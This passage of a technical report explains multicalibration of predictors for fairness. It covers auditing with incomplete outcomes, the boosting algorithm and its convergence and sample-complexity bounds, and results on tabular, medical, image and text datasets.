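Because these errors are weighted by group size, a bound of 0.12 limits the average error among members to 0.2 for a group that makes up 60% of patients, but does not limit it at all for a group of 5%. The bound from the group's own proxy is more useful than the maximum over all groups, but it can still be weak for a small group, even when the proxy seems accurate. If the proxy for a 5% group is wrong about 2% of all patients and shows a weighted error of 0.005, the true weighted error is at most 0.025, which allows an average error of up to 0.5 among members.

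### When outcomes are missing or altered

The auditor may instead have the groups and lack the outcomes. Futami and Ishida show that some kinds of incomplete data are still enough. In one of them, the auditor has a sample of people known to have Y = 1, a second sample from the whole population with no outcomes, and the population's base rate π. For each cell,

weighted gap = π × (share of known positives in the cell) − (share of everyone in the cell) × (score).

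For each cell, meaning the members of a group who share a score, an auditor can compare the share of the population who are in the cell and have Y = 1 with what that share would be if the score were right. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and women with a score of 0.4 make up 12% of confirmed cases and 4% of all patients. The share of patients who are in this cell and have the disease is 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012, but it would be 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 if the score were right. The weighted gap is the difference, −0.004. Dividing by 0.04, the cell's share of all patients, gives a gap of −0.1, so about 30% of these women have the disease and the score of 0.4 is too high.

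The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If 13% of patients have the disease, the same data give a gap of only −0.01. The confirmed cases must also be a random sample of everyone with the disease. If doctors test men more readily than women, women will be too rare among the confirmed cases and the auditor will wrongly conclude that their scores are too high. A lender can't simply use its repaid loans as the known positives for all applicants, because it made those loans to people with high scores.

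Futami and Ishida derive similar formulas for two unlabelled samples with different known base rates, and for a sample of positives, each with a probability of being positive. On four real tabular data sets, estimates from the first two kinds of data mostly agreed with those from complete outcomes. Estimates from the third were less reliable, probably because the probabilities came from a separate model and its errors carried over.

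Complete records can mislead an auditor too, if people acted on the score. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a score of 0.3, which correctly estimates their risk of dying without treatment. A hospital treats them all, the treatment halves their risk, and 150 die. An auditor who compared the scores with the recorded deaths would find them 15 percentage points too high. This apparent error would be larger for groups that the hospital treated more effectively.

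Neher and Wolfson therefore compare scores with an estimate of what would have happened under a reference treatment. They combine a model of the outcome with a model of who gets which treatment, and in large samples the average is right if either model is right. The estimate assumes that nothing unrecorded, such as a doctor's impression of how ill someone looks, affects both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is reasonable in GUSTO-I, which assigned treatments at random. It is often unreasonable for ordinary hospital records, and including more patients would not solve the problem.

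## How a multicalibrated predictor is learned, and what it costs

An audit compares scores with outcomes to find a group whose scores are wrong, and a learner can use the same comparison to correct them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives an algorithm that finds one miscalibrated cell at a time and shifts its scores until no large error remains. The method needs a lot of data, and its computing time can be prohibitive for a rich collection of groups. It also lets scores depend on group membership, which the law may forbid.

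### Shifting one cell at a time

The learner first chooses a tolerance γ, a bin width λ and a minimum group share p_min. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Go through every group in the collection and every score bin, skipping cells that hold less than a share γλ of their group.
3. In each remaining cell, compare the average score with the outcome rate. If they differ by more than γ, add the difference to the score of everyone in the cell, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
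4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass finds no cell to shift.
5. Give everyone in each bin the bin's average score.

In the earlier example, 1,000 applicants all score 0.6. This matches the repayment rate in groups A and B and among urban and rural applicants, but is wrong by 0.2 in each of the four intersections. If everyone in an intersection has the same true chance of repaying, the squared differences between scores and true chances add up to 1,000 × 0.2² = 40. Each shift corrects the scores of 250 people and reduces this total by 250 × 0.2² = 10.

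| Cell | Score before | Share who repay | Score after | Summed squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, group A | 0.6 | 80% | 0.8 | 30 |
| Rural, group A | 0.6 | 40% | 0.4 | 20 |
| Urban, group B | 0.6 | 40% | 0.4 | 10 |
| Rural, group B | 0.6 | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |

With every prediction starting at 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would first raise the predictions for groups A and B by 0.1 each. This would bring every prediction to 0.6 and reduce the summed error from 50 to 40.

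Each shift also changes who is in the other cells. Once the urban members of A have moved to 0.8, only its rural members still score 0.6, and 40% of them repay. Group A, which looked calibrated before the shift, now has a cell that is off by 0.2. In this example, the collection needs to contain only one of the four intersections, because the algorithm can then find the errors in the other three by checking the single attributes.

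### Why the shifts run out

A shift in one cell can spoil the calibration of another, so it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof tracks the summed squared error, Σ(f\* − f)², where f\* is a person's true chance and f is the current score. Suppose a cell has n people and their average true chance differs from their average score by δ. Adding δ to each score reduces the sum by

Σ(f\* − f)² − Σ(f\* − f − δ)² = 2δ · Σ(f\* − f) − nδ² = 2nδ² − nδ² = nδ²,

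with each sum running over the cell. Cutting scores off at 0 or 1 can only reduce the error further, since no true chance lies outside that range.

The algorithm shifts a cell only if the gap is larger than γ. The cell must also hold at least a share γλ of a group that itself makes up at least a share p_min of the N people, so n is at least γλ · p_min · N. Each shift therefore removes more than γ³λ · p_min · N. The sum starts at N or less and can't fall below zero, so the number of shifts is less than

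1/(γ³λ · p_min).

With γ = λ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.05, this comes to 200,000. The paper's bound has a larger constant because it allows for imprecise estimates of the outcome rates, which reduce the guaranteed progress to a sixteenth. But a score of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so the sum starts at N/4 or less. Together, the two corrections raise the figure to 800,000.

Real runs should be far shorter than 200,000 shifts. With 100,000 applicants, a run that long would require every shift to correct only 50 people, by barely more than 0.1. A single shift that corrects 5,000 people by 0.2 removes 400 times as much error. When La Cava and colleagues applied the ordinary adjustment to a logistic regression, it typically needed only a few hundred updates.

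Multiaccuracy needs fewer shifts, because the algorithm can adjust whole groups regardless of score. The bound falls to 1/(γ² · p_min), or 2,000 shifts with the same numbers.

Neither bound depends on the number of groups in the collection, so the finished predictor stays compact. It consists of the starting score and a list of corrections, such as "if the applicant is an urban member of A and currently scores 0.6, add 0.2". A lender who wants calibration on 77,520 groups has to store only the corrections the algorithm made.

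A lender with an existing model can start from that model's scores instead of a constant score, and use the algorithm to repair them.

### Reusing the same records

The proof assumes that the learner can measure each cell's outcome rate accurately. With a limited number of past loans, a cell of 50 people whose correct score is 0.6 might by luck contain 36 who repaid. The algorithm would then raise the score to 0.72, which is too high for future applicants.

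If the learner knew all the cells in advance, a large enough sample would make every estimate reliable at once. But the cells at the hundredth shift depend on the previous 99 shifts, which were based on the same records. The algorithm could visit far too many different cells for the learner to collect a sample large enough to make all their estimates reliable.

Drawing a fresh sample for every shift would avoid the problem at enormous expense. With γ = λ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.05, the total would be around 40 billion records, before constants and logarithmic factors. The 2017 paper reduces this to around 28 million by limiting what the algorithm learns from the sample. For each cell, the algorithm submits its current average score as a guess. If the guess is within γ/2 of the observed rate, it learns only that the guess is close. If the guess is off by more than γ, it receives an estimate accurate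 to within γ/4. (Between these limits, either answer is allowed.)

The paper adds random noise to this procedure to make it *differentially private*, which means that changing any one record would barely change the probabilities of its answers. The procedure therefore can't adapt much to the peculiarities of its sample, so its results also hold for new people. The "close" answers barely weaken the privacy guarantee, even if there are a great many of them. Estimates weaken it more, but the proof above limits how often the algorithm receives one.

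*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement with two sets of data. The algorithm fits possible corrections on one set, then uses the other to find the worst violation and decide when to stop.

### Searching a rich collection

Most of the computing time goes into step 2, the search for a miscalibrated cell. When there are too many groups to list, the 2017 paper uses a *weak agnostic learner* instead. This program takes people with labels between −1 and 1 and looks for a rule that correlates with the labels. It is called "weak" because, when some rule in the class has a correlation above a set level, the program only has to return a rule with at least some smaller positive correlation.

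The learner searches for miscalibration at one score by labelling each person who has that score with the outcome minus the score (halved, in the paper's version) and everyone else with 0. If a group's scores are too low, the rule that identifies its members correlates with these labels, and if they are too high, it correlates with the negatives of the labels.

In the example with a flat score of 0.6, the labels average 0.2 for urban members of A and rural members of B, and −0.2 for everyone else. A rule that assigns +1 to group A and −1 to group B has zero correlation with these labels, but one that assigns +1 to urban A and rural B, and −1 to the rest, has a correlation of 0.2. Adding 0.2 times the second rule to the scores corrects all four intersections. The program may return such a rule even if it matches no group in the collection, because any rule that correlates with the errors can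 reduce the squared error.

A fast method for learning multicalibrated predictors would also give a fast method for agnostic learning. One could train a predictor on any set of labels and use the sign of its predictions as the correlated rule. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

Agnostic learning is hard, so learning a multicalibrated predictor is hard when the collection of groups is rich. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of a general method must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. If that power were 1/4, a collection of 10⁶⁰ groups would require around 10¹⁵ steps. Probably no practical method can guarantee multicalibration for every group that an efficient computation could identify.

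A learner can still search with ordinary tools. Ye and Li's examples include ridge regression, a form of linear regression, and decision trees.

### What happens to accuracy

The same paper proves that multicalibration costs little accuracy, at least when γ is small. For any collection of groups and any chosen class of predictors, there is a γ-multicalibrated predictor f such that

average of (f − f\*)² < average of (h − f\*)² + 6γ,

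where h is the most accurate predictor in the class. Measuring squared error against actual outcomes instead of true chances adds the same expected amount to both sides, so the comparison doesn't change.

The proof adds some groups to the collection, each made up of the people whose scores from h fall in the same bin. If f is calibrated on these groups too, it improves on h by at least

average of (f − h)² − (4γ + λ).

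Large changes to the scores of h therefore improve them, up to a small allowance. Setting λ = γ makes the allowance 5γ, and ignoring bins with very few people adds another γ.

The 6γ bound is weak. At γ = 0.05 it is 0.3, but giving everyone a score of 0.5 never produces an average squared error above 0.25. At γ = 0.01 it is 0.06, still more than the 0.04 of the flat score in the example. The argument about individual shifts is more reassuring. If a lender starts from an existing model and measures each cell accurately, every shift reduces the squared error, so any loss of accuracy must come from estimation errors or from the rounding in step 5.

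For prediction, accuracy and multicalibration do not deeply conflict, because the true chances are multicalibrated for every collection of groups. A predictor can therefore become more accurate without moving away from the criterion. But when base rates differ, the true chances usually violate equalised odds, and the theorem does not remove that conflict.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a multicalibrated predictor within the class the lender started with. For example, a scorecard that only adds points for each attribute can't produce the correct scores in the four intersections.

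Some people's scores can also get worse while the total error falls. Suppose 100 people score 0.6, but half have a true chance of 0.9 and half have a true chance of 0.5. Their average chance is 0.7, so the algorithm raises all their scores by 0.1. The summed squared error falls from 5 to 4, but the scores of the second half, which were already too high, are now twice as far from the truth. Requiring calibration on that half as a separate group would prevent this, if the lender can identify its members.

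With limited data, repeated corrections may fit noise. In simulations, Ye and Li found a trade-off between calibration and prediction error, which stopping early helped to control. They also show that accuracy alone does not ensure calibration. In simulated data with two binary attributes representing gender and ethnicity, a random forest often predicted better overall than a linear model but could have larger average errors within groups.

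### How many records a learner needs

Theorists usually state data needs in terms of ε, the largest expected calibration error (ECE) allowed in any group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts older results to this scale. The original 2018 algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁷ records. Methods from 2022 and 2023 reduced this to ε⁻⁴, and a 2025 algorithm for sequential forecasts, once adapted to a fixed dataset, reduced it to ε⁻³.

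The paper then proves that ε⁻³ is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose a learner uses m scores. Rounding each prediction to the nearest score causes an error of about 1/m. If n records are spread evenly, each score has n/m of them, so chance adds an error of about √(m/n). Keeping both errors near ε requires m = 1/ε scores and n = m/ε² = 1/ε³ records. For ε = 0.01, this means 100 scores with 10,000 records each.

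Plain calibration is easier because the learner can give everyone the same score and estimate only one rate, which takes about ε⁻² records. The lower-bound proof rules out this kind of shortcut by constructing an artificial population with roughly 1/ε types of people, whose true chances rise in small steps from one type to the next. It uses a small collection of groups, chosen so that merging neighbouring types causes a visible error in at least one group. The learner must therefore estimate the rate of nearly every type to within about ε, which takes around ε⁻² records per type.

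With a fixed number of groups, the number of records needed again grows as ε⁻². Overlaps among k groups divide the population into at most 2^k pieces, and the learner can estimate the outcome rate separately in each, using about 2^k/ε² records in total. At ε = 0.01, ten groups would take about 10 million records this way, ten times as many as ε⁻³. Ignoring constants, this method needs fewer records than ε⁻³ at that value of ε only if there are six groups or fewer.

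Multicalibration is also harder than plain calibration when forecasts come one at a time and an adversary may choose the outcomes. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total multicalibration error over T forecasts must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), while plain calibration error can grow slightly more slowly. Three groups are enough for the proof if groups may depend on the forecasts: cases where the forecast is well above the true chance, well below it, or close to it.

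Many of the most data-efficient methods produce *randomised* predictors, which draw a score at random for each assessment. Two applicants with identical files can then get different scores, which is awkward for a fairness criterion. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that a learner can produce fixed scores without needing substantially more data. Its method needs about ε⁻³ records, while the best earlier method for fixed scores needed about ε⁻⁶.

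The learner can't just draw each person's score once and keep it, because this can break calibration. Suppose half of the applicants are of a type that never repays and half of a type that always does. A randomised predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 two times in three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. A third of the people who score 1/3 then repay, as do two thirds of those who score 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if each type gets one of these two scores permanently, the calibration error is at least 1/6. To avoid this, Noarov and Roth estimate a range for the true chance that each type of applicant repays, narrow for common types and wide for rare ones. They restrict the random scores to values near that range before fixing them. Applicants of common types then get scores close to their own repayment rates, and the remaining errors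 among rare types mostly cancel out.

A weaker goal than multicalibration needs less data. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies predictors that are calibrated overall and have the right average score in each group. The table compares the rates, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of groups.

| Goal or method | Rate | Records at ε = 0.1 | Records at ε = 0.01 |
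|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | ε⁻² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised scores | ε^(−5/2) | 316 | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | ε^(−8/3) | 464 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, earlier method for fixed scores | ε⁻⁶ | 1 million | 10¹² |
| Multicalibration, 2018 algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 10 million | 10¹⁴ |

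The figures are useful mainly for comparing the rows. Randomised scores reduce the data needed for calibrated multiaccuracy but not for multicalibration, which Lu and her co-authors did not expect. For fairness, needing less data may not be a good enough reason to choose calibrated multiaccuracy, because its predictors can still be wrong at particular scores within a group, as an earlier example showed.

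As in an audit, covering small groups takes far more data than covering many groups. The number of groups adds about log(number of groups)/ε² records, so at ε = 0.01, 77,520 groups add about 113,000 records to the million. But ε limits an error weighted by group size, so keeping the average error to at most 0.05 in a group that makes up 5% of the population requires ε = 0.0025. The ε⁻³ rate then gives 64 million records. This is a worst case over all possible populations, and real ones may need fewer records, but a lender with 50,000 past loans shouldn't expect a guarantee of this kind.

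Noarov and Roth's method also has to go through the groups one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* studies learners that can reach the groups only through an optimisation program, or *oracle*. The learner gives the program a weighted list of people, and the program returns the group rule that best fits the weights. The *VC dimension* d measures how rich the collection of groups is. It is the largest number of people the collection's rules can divide in every possible way. The paper's algorithm needs about d/ε³ records, whereas going through the groups one by one needs about ε⁻³ + d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million records compared with 2 million.

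Once d is at least about 1/ε, every learner that uses the oracle a reasonable number of times needs this much data, so learning without listing the groups requires the extra records. The algorithm is also efficient only in theory, because it may use the oracle about d/ε⁶ times, which is 10¹⁴ in this example.

The same paper proves that measuring the error of someone else's predictor can take more computation than learning a good one. To find the group with the largest ECE, an auditor has to consider whether each score is too high or too low, which gives 2^m combinations for m scores, or about 10³⁰ for 100 scores. For some collections, even approximating the answer is NP-hard, although the oracle runs quickly. The swap error is stricter because it allows a different worst group at each score, but it needs only 2m searches, so a regulator with a rich collection of groups may find it easier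 to measure.

### Scores that depend on group membership

The lender can apply the correction for urban members of group A only if it knows whether an applicant belongs to A. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that multicalibration tacitly assumes complete freedom to vary scores by group. If the groups are racial, the law may forbid this, or the lender may not know an applicant's race when they apply.

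In a proposed *agnostic* version of multicalibration, the auditor can define groups by facts the predictor doesn't see. "Agnostic" here means that a perfect solution may not exist. Suppose a lender sees the same facts about everyone, but 80% of one group repay and only 40% of the other. The lender has to give everyone the same score, which can't be right for both groups, so the definition has to allow some unavoidable error in addition to the tolerance ε.

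One option is to set the allowed error at the smallest worst-case error that any predictor could achieve. Haghtalab and colleagues reject this because it rewards predictors for spreading similar people over several score bins for no good reason. The error is measured separately in each bin, so spreading people out can reduce the largest error. Finding the best way to spread them can also require a number of records proportional to the number of distinct applicant profiles.

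The modified definition instead allows the smallest possible worst-case error in the groups' average scores. It also requires the same score for any two people whose visible facts make them equally likely to belong to each group. When the visible facts are enough to make the true chances the same in all groups, the allowance is zero and the definition reduces to the ordinary one. A small change to the usual algorithm satisfies the modified definition with about as much data as the original needs.

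The allowance can permit larger errors for minorities, because it weights errors by group size. In the example above, suppose the group that repays 80% of the time makes up 10% of applicants. The score that minimises the larger of the two weighted errors is 0.44, since 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.44) = 0.9 × (0.44 − 0.4) = 0.036. This score is 0.04 too high for the majority and 0.36 too low for the minority. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse everyone, including the minority applicants, 80% of whom would repay.

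The lender also still needs to know how likely applicants with each set of visible facts are to belong to each group. Two applicants who differ only in their savings must get the same score unless savings affect those probabilities or help define one of the groups. Race is not an input to the predictor, but if the groups are racial, the visible facts affect its scores only through what they reveal about race. A lender who must not use race might reasonably doubt that this complies with the law.

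## What experiments on real data have found

Ordinary training often produces scores that are already close to multicalibrated for the groups an auditor would list, at least on tabular data about people. Explicit multicalibration has helped most where the original scores were poor for some groups and there was plenty of data to correct them.

### Tables of personal data

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad comparison in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, using five tables of personal data, two image datasets and two text datasets. For each dataset, they listed 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, and left out any group that made up less than 0.5% of the data.

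The experiments tested ways to correct the scores of ordinary trained models. Two of the methods were for multicalibration: the original 2017 algorithm, and a family of algorithms by Haghtalab and colleagues that treat the task as a two-player game. The others were older calibration methods that ignore groups. One of these, *isotonic regression*, replaces the scores with the rising step function that best fits the outcomes.

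The table gives the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group on MEPS, a US survey of medical care with about 11,000 people. The measure is a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that averages over neighbouring scores instead of using fixed bins. It is calculated within each group, so small groups count as much as large ones.

| Model | Ordinary training | 2017 algorithm | Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithms | Isotonic regression |
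|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither algorithm produced a statistically significant improvement in the first three models, which already tend to be well calibrated. The other three are known for poor probability estimates, and the 2017 algorithm greatly reduced their worst error. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the same reduction, though it uses no information about the groups.

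The 2017 algorithm's column contains the same number six times, and its accuracy was 83.5% each time. Hansen and colleagues let it use between 5% and 100% of the training data, so the most likely explanation is that the best setting left no data for training the original model. That makes the improvement less impressive. Only 17% of the people in this dataset have Y = 1, according to Tax and colleagues, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right about 83% of the time. The correction improved the probabilities for the support vector machine's worst group, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 85.7% to 83.5%, which made yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5 hardly better than predicting "no" for everyone.

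On three of the other tables (census incomes, bank marketing and credit-card defaults), multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 for the well-calibrated models. On HMDA, a set of US mortgage applications, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.07. Hansen and colleagues think this is because ordinary training left larger calibration errors there. A gain of that size could matter to a lender, since it might move a group's scores across a threshold. Hansen and colleagues repeated the table experiments with a second list of groups and reached much the same conclusions.

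### Images and text

Multicalibration helped large neural networks trained on images and text more. The 2017 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The largest improvement was on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to detect cancer, where one network's error fell from about 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy.

Civil Comments is a set of online comments that a model has to rate as toxic or not. Its groups included comments with words such as "Muslim" or "Black". If scores for those comments are too low, a platform may leave up abuse aimed at the people mentioned. DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, had a worst-group error of 0.060. The 2017 algorithm reduced this to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

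Isotonic regression did not always perform best. On Amazon product reviews, it reduced another network's error only from 0.094 to 0.078. The 2017 algorithm reduced it to 0.047 but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Hansen and colleagues sensibly recommend first running an ordinary calibration method, which takes little computing time and has no settings to tune, and then checking whether the worst group's error is still too large.

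### What the correction costs

The main drawback of the multicalibration algorithm is that it leaves less data for training the network. It needs records that the network has not partly memorised, so some must be held back from training.

On the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest calibration error for the worst group when they held back 40% of the training records for calibration, but the highest accuracy when they held back 10%. The better-calibrated version was about two percentage points less accurate. Using the same records for training and calibration worked about as well on the mortgage data, but on the credit-card data it raised the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many of the models.

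This is consistent with the 2017 proof that each accurate correction reduces squared error, because the proof compares a model with its own corrected version. A lender has to compare the corrected version with the model it could have trained on all its records.

Tuning is also slow. The results in the table come from the best of many settings, chosen on validation data, and many other settings made the scores worse or left them unchanged. No setting was reliably good. Across 30 combinations of tabular dataset and model, at least 15 different configurations of Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithms came out best in one combination or another. Trying every configuration took one or two hours for 100,000 held-out records, and longer for images and text.

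The choice of measure can change how much a method appears to help. For the decision tree on MEPS, Haghtalab and colleagues' method reduced the worst group's ECE from 0.261 to 0.156 when the scores were sorted into ten fixed bins, but the smoothed error fell only from 0.166 to 0.155. The two measures nearly agreed on datasets with more than 100,000 examples.

### Why minimising loss can be enough

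Błasiok and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to work well. They prove that for most network sizes, a neural network with the lowest possible squared loss for its size is multicalibrated for every group that a much smaller network can identify.

Suppose a network with n nodes isn't multicalibrated, because a small network with k nodes computes a function whose correlation with the larger network's errors exceeds γ. Adding a suitable multiple of this function to the scores reduces the squared loss by more than γ². The corrected predictor is also a network, with only about k more nodes. So if the original had the lowest loss for its size, a slightly larger network can reduce the loss by more than γ². The lowest achievable loss starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so improvements this large can occur at only a limited number of sizes.

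More exactly, if a network's loss is at most ε above the minimum for its size, its multicalibration error is at most √(α + ε), except at no more than (k + 2)/α unlucky sizes. With k = 100, α = 0.01 and ε = 0, the error is at most 0.1 except at no more than 10,200 sizes, about 1% of all sizes up to a million. Adding a small per-node penalty to the loss avoids the unlucky sizes.

The limit applies to an error weighted by group size, so covering small groups again requires a much stricter limit. At 0.0025, the figure calculated earlier for a group of 5%, the theorem allows up to 16 million unlucky network sizes, so it guarantees nothing for a network with fewer than 16 million nodes.

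Błasiok and colleagues also warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". Their theorem describes the best network of each size. It doesn't establish whether the usual training methods find such a network, or how many records they need. The argument also doesn't cover simple models, which can't be enlarged slightly to include a correction. Minimising the loss of a logistic regression doesn't even guarantee overall calibration.

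Yet logistic regression did about as well as the neural network on MEPS, so something else must be at work there. A simulation by Ye and Li suggests what it might be. Least-squares training of a linear model ensures that

Σ xⱼ · (y − f(x)) = 0, for every feature j,

where the sum runs over the training records. If feature j is 1 for women and 0 for men, the errors for women must add up to zero. Ordinary logistic regression satisfies the same equation, unless a penalty on large coefficients disturbs it. A model of this kind is therefore right on average, in its training data, for every group that has its own column.

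The random forest in the same simulation had no such constraint, which may explain why its average errors within groups could be larger than the linear model's. When Ye and Li removed the gender and ethnicity columns, the linear model's group errors also grew. A lender who deletes race and sex from the data, perhaps to be fair, may therefore lose some calibration that ordinary training would have provided. However, the equation covers only average errors in groups defined by a single column, so it doesn't rule out the earlier case in which everyone scores 0.6 and all four intersections are wrong.

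### Finding the groups with boosted trees

Earlier multicalibration methods saw little use in industry. Tax and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of defining groups, the computing time needed for long lists of groups, and the risk of making a working model worse. They designed MCGrad, which starts from a list of features, to avoid all three problems.

MCGrad uses *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by earlier trees. The model's current score is one of the inputs, so a branch can end in a set such as "under 30, rents, and scores between 0.6 and 0.7". This set is a cell in the sense used throughout this report, but it does not have to be listed in advance. Training pushes the average error in these sets towards zero.

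The corrections change people's scores, so they also change which cell each person belongs to. MCGrad therefore runs again with the new scores as input. On four of the larger census datasets, it took between 20 and 35 rounds. It stops when the *log loss*, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, starts to rise on validation data. If the first round would raise it, MCGrad keeps the original model.

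Each branch must also contain at least 160 people, and the sum of f(x) · (1 − f(x)) over those people must be at least 20. At a score of 0.01, each person adds only 0.0099, so the branch needs about 2,000 people. Without these minimums, a tree could reduce scores to almost zero just because a small branch happened to contain nobody with Y = 1.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million records, starting from a logistic regression each time. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error, using the measure that compares errors with the noise expected by chance. The other tree-based method takes a list of groups as input.

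| Method | Groups generated from all features | Groups listed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Other tree-based method | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| 2017 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The middle column favours MCGrad, because the methods that work from a list were not given those groups. The last column is a fairer comparison, and there MCGrad was only slightly ahead of the other tree-based method. Using only the features that define the groups, it still matched a method that was given the groups themselves. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the 2017 algorithm.

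Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, who found isotonic regression competitive and warned of a possible loss of accuracy. The conflict seems smaller on the datasets where both teams worked with few records. MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8% on MEPS and 4% on the credit-card data, while its best result, 93%, came from the employment data, which has 3.2 million records. The measure explains part of this pattern, because even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected error of about 1.6 in a single group, and the maximum over many groups will be higher. The logistic regression on MEPS started at 3.9, so there was little room for detectable improvement.

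The starting model also affects how much calibration improves. A logistic regression without terms that combine features misses interactions between them, which boosted trees are good at finding. MCGrad improved the log loss by 10.4% on average, so some of its gain in calibration probably came from turning a simple model into a stronger one. A boosted model trained from scratch might have achieved part of that gain.

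The results from Meta's products are a better test in this respect. On one platform, 27 models already used boosted trees followed by Platt scaling, a common calibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. In live comparisons, the version with MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of them, and Meta adopted it. On a second platform, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models. The median improvement was 1.4%, and the median overall calibration error fell by 54%.

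Some models got worse, and in a later round with 65 models, overall calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad cases from the platform and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations. That explanation is plausible, but engineers elsewhere will make the same mistakes.

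These production figures are good evidence that the method is practical and commercially valuable, but weak evidence about fairness, because they measure ranking, log loss and calibration for all users together.

### Medical risk scores

Some of the largest gains come from medicine. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied two widely used tools, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular risk and FRAX for fracture risk, to more than a million patients each. They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

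Both tools were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the groups. Barda and colleagues then applied an adapted version of the 2017 algorithm. They compared each group's average predicted risk with its actual rate, and measured how much the result varied between groups. The correction reduced the variance by 98.8% for the cardiovascular tool and by 94.3% for FRAX, so the standard deviation fell to about a ninth and a quarter of its original size, respectively.

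Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of such studies, the smallest group had 5,000 patients, and the algorithm was tested on a held-out 30% of the data. In a group of 5,000 with a risk of 5%, the standard deviation of the observed rate is about 0.3 percentage points.

The contrast with the tables of personal data makes sense because Hansen and colleagues trained each model on the same population they tested it on. Barda and colleagues started from existing formulas, and they note that medical models are often badly calibrated for groups that were rare in their development data. A hospital that adopts a score from elsewhere therefore has more reason to correct it than a lender who has just trained a model on its own customers.

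The 98.8% figure concerns group averages, so it is closer to a test of multiaccuracy than of multicalibration. The test patients also came from the same health-care organisation as those used for the correction. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, note that medical models often perform worse when the place or period changes, and that earlier work gave only theoretical reasons to expect such corrections to still work after such a change.

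*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* tested whether correcting for one attribute at a time is enough. Its models predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, using data on 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. One version of each model was corrected for ethnoracial group and gender separately, and another for combinations of the two.

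| Reduction in calibration error within the combined groups | Adult hospital data | Children's hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting each attribute separately | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| Correcting the combinations | 21.2% | 27.2% |

The models' ability to rank patients changed by no more than 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the adults, correcting the combinations doubled the gain, as expected from the earlier argument about intersections. The difference was smaller for the children. When the tolerance and minimum group size were small enough, the models overfitted, and the improvement in calibration on the training data did not fully carry over to new patients.

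### How much the smallest groups can show

The smallest combined group in the adult data, American Indian and Alaska Native men, accounts for about 176 visits (0.11%), half of which were in the test data. If those 88 visits were spread evenly over ten score bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. The study averaged results over 100 random splits, which makes the comparison between methods steadier but does not remove the error caused by the small sample.

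The same problem affects the results on MEPS. A group with 0.5% of the people has about 55 members in the full dataset, so the standard deviation of its outcome rate is about 0.05. Chance could easily produce the difference between worst-group errors of 0.086 and 0.076. Hansen and colleagues report how much their results varied over five splits into training and validation data, but they used the same test set throughout, so the reported variation excludes chance differences in who was in the test set. Their finding of no significant gain is therefore compatible with a modest gain that 11,000 records are too few to detect.

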